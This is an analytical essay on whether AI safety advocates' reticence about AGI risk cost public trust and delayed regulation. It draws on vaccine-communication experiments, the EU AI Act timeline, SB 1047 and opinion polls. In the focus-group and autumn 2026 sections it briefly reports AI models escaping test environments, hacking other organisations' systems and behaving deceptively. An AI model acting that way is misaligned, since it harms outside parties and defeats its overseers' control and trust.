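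McLean's sample of 17 is small, and the interviews were loosely structured. If eight people said the community was insular, the other nine did not necessarily disagree, because they may never have discussed it. The interviewees were also insiders guessing how outsiders saw them. Still, their answers suggest that silence was one complaint among many, and that people found it suspicious partly because of the money and influence that accompanied it.

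Transformer described those other causes in an earlier article, and all of them could exist even in a group that said exactly what it thought. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it was also Transformer's main funder. Safety researchers had friends, partners and former colleagues at the companies they were supposed to scrutinise. Many published on LessWrong instead of in academic journals, which saved time but gave up the trust that people place in peer review. One Harvard researcher compared academics' traditional suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

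People may also distrust the conclusions more than the messengers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that even AI experts often respond sceptically to research on catastrophic risk. Someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd may think less of a researcher who states it openly.

### Polls and experiments

The polls that Transformer cites do not measure trust in people who fear AGI. The Pew Research Center found that the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public interest, but it asked about scientists in general. An NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But people who dislike AI might trust its critics more, or distrust everybody involved with it. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among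 concerns about AI in every demographic group. People may never have heard the argument, or may have heard it and not been convinced.

Experiments on vaccines provide better evidence about openness, because researchers can give people different messages and compare their reactions. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports such a study of more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but increased their trust in the health authorities. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, vague reassurance did worse than openness on both measures, reducing acceptance as well as trust.

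This suggests that if the adviser tells the aide the testing bill would probably not prevent a disaster, he may be less likely to support it but more likely to believe her next time. Telling him makes sense if she expects to need his trust for years, but not if this bill is the last chance to pass anything. If she vaguely reassures him that the bill will keep AI safe, she might lose both his support and his trust.

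Trust can also depend on what happens later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults either a confident announcement about how well vaccines worked or one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then saw conflicting information. Trust in the government fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had seen the confident version, a fairly small effect. In an experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues found that giving a range of possible results did not reduce people's willingness to take a hypothetical vaccine. When the results turned out worse than expected but within the range, the earlier warning partly protected people's confidence in the vaccine.

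These results support giving a range of dates for AGI rather than a single year or no forecast. They are weaker evidence about an adviser who hides her opinion, because participants learned that an official announcement might have been wrong, not that the official had privately believed something else. Discovering deliberate concealment might well damage trust more, but neither experiment tested this.

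Balanced messages may be especially useful with a doubtful audience. A British trial summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health compared a message urging people to get vaccinated with one that set out the evidence on both sides. Overall, people trusted the balanced message no less than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. Many of the officials whom safety advocates most need to convince are similarly sceptical.

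Overstating uncertainty can also reduce trust. In a 2026 experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, some participants read an official statement that vaccines do not cause autism, and others read a newer version saying that a link could not be ruled out. The second group trusted the health authority less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The newer version exaggerated the doubt, because scientists had good evidence against a link. Experts do disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but an adviser who is fairly sure of her own view would still mislead people by claiming to have no idea.

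Silence may also leave people to imagine their own explanations. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of those, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing. But respondents were explaining their own distrust after the fact, and someone who already distrusts the government may notice gaps that others would ignore.

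None of these polls, interviews or experiments separates the effect of silence about AGI from the effects of wealth, insularity or ties to AI companies. An experiment could do so by describing the same adviser, with the same funders and friends, to several groups of people. One group would learn that she had told officials everything she believed, another that she had left out her fear of extinction, and a third that she had denied it when asked. Researchers could then vary her funders to see whether people forgave her silence more readily when she had no rich donors. Vaccine officials are an imperfect substitute for such an adviser because most people already have some opinion of health authorities, whereas many have never heard of the people who fear AGI.

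## Did silence delay government action?

An official who trusts a warning still needs time to act on it. Suppose advisers convince a government in January 2030 that AGI will arrive in January 2034. If they are right, but the government needs seven years to pass a law and put it into effect, the law will start to apply three years after AGI arrives.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, will have taken a little over seven years. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and national governments and the European Parliament negotiated changes. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of its rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start two years later.

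Companies needed technical standards to tell them how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated), the Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and published their first standard in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission published its plan to postpone them on 19 November 2025, and the change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the rules would have started. They now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

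When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known language model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT was 19 months away. The Parliament and national governments had to add, during the negotiations, a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. By September 2026, the standards bodies had still published nothing, and AI was scoring 94% on the FrontierMath problems, by Todd's count.

The Act shows how slowly a complicated law can move, but the postponed rules are not about AGI. They cover high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Not everyone regrets the delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complained that the EU had given itself more time without fixing this.

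Governments can also move faster. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission published the original package. A ban is quicker partly because nobody has to write a standard for complying with it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in under seven months, although the governor vetoed it.

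Still, a law as elaborate as the AI Act should be proposed about seven years before the world will need it. MIRI (2024) polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, which left about two years to get a law proposed. A cautious person would plan for an earlier date than the median. In 2020, Cotra forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and a 10% chance by 2031. Counting back seven years puts the deadline for proposing a law at 2045 for the first date and 2024 for the second. Somebody who accepted her figures and kept quiet because AGI was probably decades away has already missed the 2024 deadline.

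### Waiting for a fire alarm

People who keep quiet often mean to speak up later, once the danger is clearer. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that they would wait too long, because no event short of AGI itself would make everyone agree that it was time to act.

He based this on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire as smoke began to pour into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

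If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25^3). Only three of the eight groups (38%) reported it, so the students were evidently influencing one another. Each was unsure about the smoke and did not want to look panicky, so he kept a calm face and glanced at the others. They looked calm for the same reason, and he took this as evidence that nothing was wrong.

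A fire alarm solves this problem without providing much evidence of a fire. Most alarms are false, and Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke under a door is much stronger evidence. But when the alarm rings, everybody knows everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky concluded that people who hesitate over smoke are mainly afraid of embarrassment, even if they think they are unsure whether there is a fire.

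A researcher who privately expects AGI soon but appears calm in public has the same effect as the actors in the experiment. Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two equally famous ones stayed quiet. The audience would naturally have assumed the silent two agreed. He then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a pause, only two panelists answered, and they sounded much less sure than before. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best score was then 50 to 60%. Within months, a new system reached about 70%.

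Yudkowsky thought that even the experts would get little warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were striking, and he acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argued that both situations feel the same to the people in them.

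The results of the smoke experiment may not apply to every kind of danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the presence of others does not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can even encourage them. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents. People seem to hold each other back mainly when they can't tell whether there is an emergency. That has been the case with AGI so far, but if AI obviously caused a disaster, people might encourage each other to act.

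Yudkowsky was urging researchers to start work on alignment, not to lobby governments, and the following year MIRI announced it would leave outreach to others. But his argument applies equally to politicians, who have even more reason to fear looking foolish.

### The near-taboo on slowing AI down

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace described a silence about policy. She had spent months asking people who feared extinction from AI why they did not try to slow it down. They were careful not to speed AI up, but most dismissed the idea of slowing it and then avoided thinking about it. She found it odd that people who were prepared to design a perfectly good superintelligence thought it unrealistic to ask others not to build a bad one. She agreed with another writer that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, though she cautioned that she knew only part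 of a large community.

The most common reason they gave was that a slowdown would affect only careful developers, so a reckless company or a hostile country would win the race. Grace answered with simple games in which two players each choose whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 point, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 points from the other. In the later versions, building may also destroy everything, in which case both players lose 10 points. The table gives one player's average score.

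| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building is safe, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. If building is certain to destroy everything, neither should build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each does best by copying the other, so two players who could reassure each other would both hold back.

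On these numbers, a player who builds alone scores 9 − 20p on average, where p is the chance of destruction, so building alone is worthwhile whenever p is below 45%. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, which would make the situation an ordinary arms race. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction loses a player 100 points instead of 10, the average score becomes 9 − 110p, and building alone is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%. Small changes in the assumptions therefore determine whether there is a race. Grace said her numbers were made up, and claimed only that people should not take a race for granted.

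Other people told her that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends who worked at AI companies. She replied that those friends did not want to die either, and that people outside the AI safety community could campaign instead if its members felt awkward. Some thought the public could never understand the problem, but she said she used to explain it to Uber drivers before the pandemic and could not remember having any trouble. Others expected that a huge effort would gain only a year or two. She thought even one year would be valuable, because alignment research would continue and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020.

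Grace was less convincing about regulators. Many people worried that officials who did not understand AI would write bad laws, and she answered that ignorant regulation slows things down all the time. It does, but a clumsy law might slow medical software more than it slows the most powerful models.

Most of the neglected options she listed were undramatic. Campaigners could try to persuade funders and chip makers to stop helping, or organise researchers who feared their own work so they could jointly refuse to do it. Companies could agree in advance which results would make them pause, as geneticists had agreed on limits to their experiments at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Governments could restrict the supply of chips. None of these options requires a world government, and several would have taken years to prepare.

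Some of the silence came from pessimism rather than a taboo. MIRI said it had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of an international halt had seemed so obvious. People who don't propose a policy because they think it is hopeless aren't hiding anything. But there was also social pressure. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* that the institute would never have published its call for a six-month pause if it had listened to what everyone in the community was telling it.

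### Did the letters of 2023 move governments?

The institute published that open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May. On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, and on 1 November the British government opened an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park.

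If public warnings produced all this within eight months, people who kept quiet for years may have wasted a lot of time. But Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that the timing pointed mainly to impressive new language models, not to any special push by effective altruists. The order of events partly supports him. The Senate hearing came before the May statement, so the statement can't have caused it, and senators had an obvious reason to question the head of the company that made ChatGPT even without the March letter.

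MIRI also gave ChatGPT credit for changing opinion, but it called the May statement pivotal, along with public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in AI. MIRI had just made communication a priority, so it had some motive to believe that communication worked, but it also had one good piece of evidence. At a Senate forum on AI that year, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. ChatGPT explains why senators wanted to talk about AI, but somebody trying a chatbot for the first time is more likely to worry about cheating at school than about extinction. The warnings probably had more influence on what the senators discussed than on their decision to meet.

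Hinton, who gave the most influential of those warnings, could hardly have given it much earlier. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, so he had no fear of imminent AGI to hide in 2018. Most people who had short timelines then were much less famous, and some of them had already spoken out. Neither Bostrom's 2014 bestseller nor his institute's work for Finland's foreign ministry led any government to pass a law about AGI.

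That record suggests that officials would have ignored more warnings of the same kind. It is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to a determined campaign, which nobody had tried. Until 2023, MIRI had spent most of its time on research and on talking to technical people, so it had little chance to discover that other people might listen. It was surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers responded that year.

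Barnett also used the events of 2023 to answer Yudkowsky. In 2011 Yudkowsky had imagined a small team building AGI in a basement, with no visible effects until the end. Instead, companies sold increasingly powerful models to the public, and governments could watch them improve. Barnett expected regulation to come by default and to become stricter as models became more powerful. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would have sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models. If he was right, earlier silence did little harm, and a hasty law was the greater danger.

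But regulation that comes by default may come late. The median MIRI researcher expected AGI by about 2032, three years before Barnett's date. Barnett also pointed to Biden's order as a clear sign that society would deal with the problem, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Governments had noticed the danger by then, but too few powerful people wanted to keep the rules.

The year 2023 also did not produce the kind of agreement that a fire alarm does. The day after the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) urged people to concentrate on AI systems already in use and their immediate successors, and to listen to those who had long warned about the harm such systems did. Yudkowsky was right that the signs would always be arguable, but too pessimistic about whether people would discuss AGI before they agreed.

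Earlier candour would therefore probably not have produced an AGI law before ChatGPT, but it might have left governments better prepared when they became interested. The Commission was already writing a law on AI in 2020, so its officials were at least willing to hear about AI's dangers. If people worried about AGI had persuaded them to include general-purpose models from the beginning, the chapter on them might still not have applied before August 2025, because the whole Act had to pass together. But an earlier start could have helped with the standards for those models, which the Commission had still not asked anyone to write in October 2026.

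MIRI now wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects if they decide to. Officials can prepare one without agreeing that AGI is near. It would also have been natural to propose in 2018. Having such plans ready also gives some protection against hasty laws, because politicians under pressure to act tend to adopt whatever proposal already exists.

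### Climate scientists and understatement

Climate scientists have a longer record of saying less than they feared. James Hansen, who then ran a NASA climate institute, complained about it in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). A lawyer for car manufacturers had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in private conversations and emails. He thought this caution was dangerous because ice sheets respond slowly, so by the time the damage was obvious it might be impossible to stop.

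In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found that major scientific assessments had underestimated several effects of warming and had overestimated them less often. They blamed habits that scientists admire, such as restraint and a dispassionate tone, which make a dramatic forecast look unprofessional even when the evidence supports it. AI researchers have similar habits, and Todd also found underestimates when he compared forecasts with results.

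The reasons for silence were different, however. Glaciologists who kept quiet were protecting their reputations or the standards of their profession. People who kept quiet about AGI feared that warnings would prompt others to race to build it, a fear with no counterpart in climate science. The founding of OpenAI gave them some grounds for it. Climate scientists could also check their forecasts against measurements of temperature and ice, whereas nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI takeover against past cases.

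Climate change also suggests that candour doesn't always bring quick action. Hansen himself spoke openly in June 1988, when he told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was really getting warmer, and newspapers put his testimony on their front pages. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions, came into force in 2005, and the United States never joined it. The 17-year delay did harm, but cutting emissions in 2005 still reduced later warming. A law on AGI that came 17 years after the warning might be too late to prevent any of the harm.

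## How do the public and politicians respond to plain warnings?

How much harm silence about AGI does depends partly on whether anyone would have listened to a warning. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argued that officials are more willing to listen than their advisers think. He described a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest said that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

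An official who dines with Soares is probably more worried about AI than most officials. Some people also told Soares that politicians at such dinners just say what they think their supporters want to hear. But the story shows that advisers can misjudge their audience, because the guests were protecting the official from an idea the official already believed.

Soares wanted people to name the danger they actually feared, without seeming ashamed of it. A campaigner could do this politely by telling a senator that he didn't have to agree, offering to explain, and working with him on other issues in the meantime. Soares called it cowardly to fear superintelligence but talk only about terrorists with biological weapons, or to say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention while believing the chance is large. Another commenter had noticed that many critics of effective altruism already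 believed its members used the tiny-chance argument, and disliked them for it.

One reader who agreed with much of Soares's view thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener found it strange. The listener may wonder whether the speaker sees them as an idiot, and may not feel free to ask for reasons. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe.

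### Would blunter language have saved SB 1047?

SB 1047, a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Friends of Soares helped draft it, and he advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts were mild, and the legislature weakened the bill before passing it.

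One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was completely wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that an even milder one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had been too mild to be convincing. He argued that people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, so politicians looked for another motive and decided that the bill was meant to protect established companies from competition. He said that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance both talked about AI as if it were an ordinary industry, with Cruz saying that regulation would set America behind China and Vance saying that it would entrench the existing companies.

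The veto fits both theories because both predicted it. Suppose the drafter and Soares each gave such a bill a 60% chance of failing, the drafter because it alarmed people and Soares because it did not alarm them enough. Someone undecided between them before the veto should still be undecided afterwards. Only a blunter bill could have tested one theory against the other, because the drafter would have expected it to do worse and Soares would have expected it to do better. Soares accepted that the evidence did not favour either of them. The remarks by Cruz and Vance slightly support his theory, but neither man had any say over a Californian bill, and both might have said the same about a blunter one.

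The two sides also interpreted other events differently. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Cruz's dismissive tone discouraged some of Soares's friends, but Soares was pleased that a senator had raised the subject at all.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares thought he had better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which states their fear of extinction in its title. Before publication, they asked many people to endorse it, and Soares described how each group responded.

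| People approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Celebrities they did not know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| People working in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People they could reach through a distant personal connection | Almost all thought the subject important, and most endorsed the book |

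The endorsements are a selected sample. A publisher could print the same ten favourable quotations whether 10 or 90 out of 100 readers admired a book. Soares addressed this for the security professionals by saying how many he had asked. But he and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, and they asked only seven people. Even if they had picked the seven at random, five favourable answers would be compatible with a true share of about 36% to 92%. A person can also call a book important without believing the claim in its title.

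The officials' behaviour is more informative. When Soares wrote the essay, no member of Congress who had praised the book in private was willing to do so in public. The private praise supports his claim that politicians will listen, but their refusal to repeat it publicly suggests that they still thought open agreement would harm them. The friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements and said they were "slightly breaking" a belief about what people in Washington would accept. The friend was still unsure whether the bill should have been blunter, because bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

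The book reached politicians, including Bernie Sanders, who met with its authors, but its effect on opinion is harder to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and debate about the book at Harvard University in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of about three people.

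Newcomers changed their minds most. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. Plain speech seems able to persuade people who are willing to spend an evening on it. But these people had chosen to come, most were already worried, and they answered the second survey while the event was fresh. The survey also had no comparison group, so some or all of the change may have come from sitting in a room full of worried people rather than from the book's argument.

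### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to different messages at random. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this to test a common complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none.

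The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought present harms were much more likely.

The results on distraction were mixed. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, which makes it more likely that some will appear true by luck. In the third and largest study, people who read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first study, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harm.

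The experiments suggest that an honest warning about extinction is unlikely to make readers stop caring about biased hiring software. They are weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time for meetings and hearings.

Making people believe a warning is also easier than making them act on it. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and several partners asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs did best, children also did very well, and existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it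 fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They suggested that people avoid reminders of their own death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can picture in their own lives. They also noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letters, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 with news of suicides linked to chatbots.

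However, their method only ranks messages against one another, so it does not measure whether any message works on its own. Someone who found all four messages persuasive would still have to pick one as the least compelling. Three sentences are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist, and without that sentence its average was about zero.

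People's response to a warning may depend as much on who gives it as on what it is about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to rate a script as they heard it. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described a real incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and disaster now seemed less far-fetched to them.

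Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Focus groups are also small. But if the finding is right, it limits what candour could have achieved in 2018, when a researcher who feared AGI had no such incident to describe. It also suggests that the same warning would be more persuasive now.

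Participants in the first round supported all six policies they heard about, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for a testing law without convincing people that extinction is a risk. But a halt to AGI makes little sense unless the danger is extreme, so campaigners who want one may have to explain the danger.

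### How worried are people?

The polls of 2026 appear to contradict one another, mainly because they asked different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters surveyed around the start of June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the much higher figure in its title. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely.

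Fear of extinction had not made AI a priority for many voters by June. In a survey by The Argument, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, and about 2% thought so and did. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters.

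One explanation is that they did not really believe the warning. In the EA Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter warned that people asked about an unfamiliar idea will give an answer, but one that is easily swayed and won't affect how they vote. Another explanation is that they believed the warning but saw nothing they could do. Either way, they had already heard it, and repeating it might not help unless it came with something to support.

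People also fear other harms from AI more than extinction or loss of control. Earlier in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about AI's effect on misinformation. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI doing so autonomously. An official who hears only about AI escaping control therefore hears about the danger that fewer voters fear, although the official's advisers may be right that it is worse.

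Support for action was nevertheless very broad. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Most of the public therefore wants slower development, but not the halt that Soares and Yudkowsky want.

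### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear to him in private. His account is first-hand, since he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he named nobody.

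Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Fortune (2026) noted that this time two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced AI, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

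Sceptics suspected that the warnings were hype. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That answers the charge against him but not against his former colleagues. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant telling investors about the risks. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, proposed this as a test, since an honest company would have to include extinction among those risks.

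Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk had surged, helped by AI companies' chief executives calling for a slowdown. But the audience was already uneasy, and the same post might have had far fewer readers in 2024. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also issued warnings a few days before Coxon.

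Attention did not obviously change people's general opinion of AI. At the end of September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. They may still have become more afraid of extinction, but the poll did not track that fear over time. In October, more people feared AI than feared a loved one becoming seriously ill (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*), though many may have been thinking of their jobs.

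Governments also acted that autumn. The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* has headlines about a new dialogue between America and China on 29 September and an accord between six AI companies and the White House on 13 October. According to *AISN #73*, American and Chinese leaders had already met in Beijing in May to discuss AI safety, and by then powerful new models had made the subject much more visible in Washington. Without evidence from the negotiators, nobody can say whether Coxon's post hastened either agreement.

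The same caution applies to Britain. In a speech on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain will seek an international agreement while it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham could have been responding to Coxon, to the summer's incidents or to voters. In December 2025, nine months before the resignation, a survey of 2,911 British adults for Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* had found that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled. The speech shows that the head of a major government could talk openly about losing control of AI. It did not commit Britain to a new law, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

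### A popular cause can become a partisan one

In the November 2026 midterms, Americans' anger about AI was mostly about data centres. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this anger helped Democrats win control of Congress, while groups that spent heavily on pro-AI candidates struggled. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, did not think AI had decided many votes outside certain local races, but thought strong AI laws had become much more likely. In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more cited other issues, such as the cost of living.

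The result also makes it easier for AI safety to become a Democratic cause. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By 2026 it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Concern among conservatives barely changed, so this is not yet a backlash. The poll does not show whether warnings caused the gap, and President Trump's support for the AI industry may have done more to split voters along party lines.

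A cause identified with one party can lose its gains when that party is voted out, as happened with President Biden's order on AI. Engagious's focus groups offer some hope of avoiding this. Conservative participants distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but reluctantly accepted specific measures after hearing about the dangers. Some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

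Anton Leicht, the commentator who opposes a mass movement, sees another danger, that popular demands such as a ban on new data centres may not make good policy. In the midterms, for example, voters restricted data centres in dozens of places but did not vote on how to test a dangerous model. A shortage of data centres might slow AI development, but it might also move the work to another country. Leicht admitted to Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

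Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, called this attitude "anti-politics". He argued that Congress would pass AI laws with or without the safety community, and that the groups that took part would decide what was in them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, thought campaigners should start with whatever worried their listeners and bring up extinction by "side roads".

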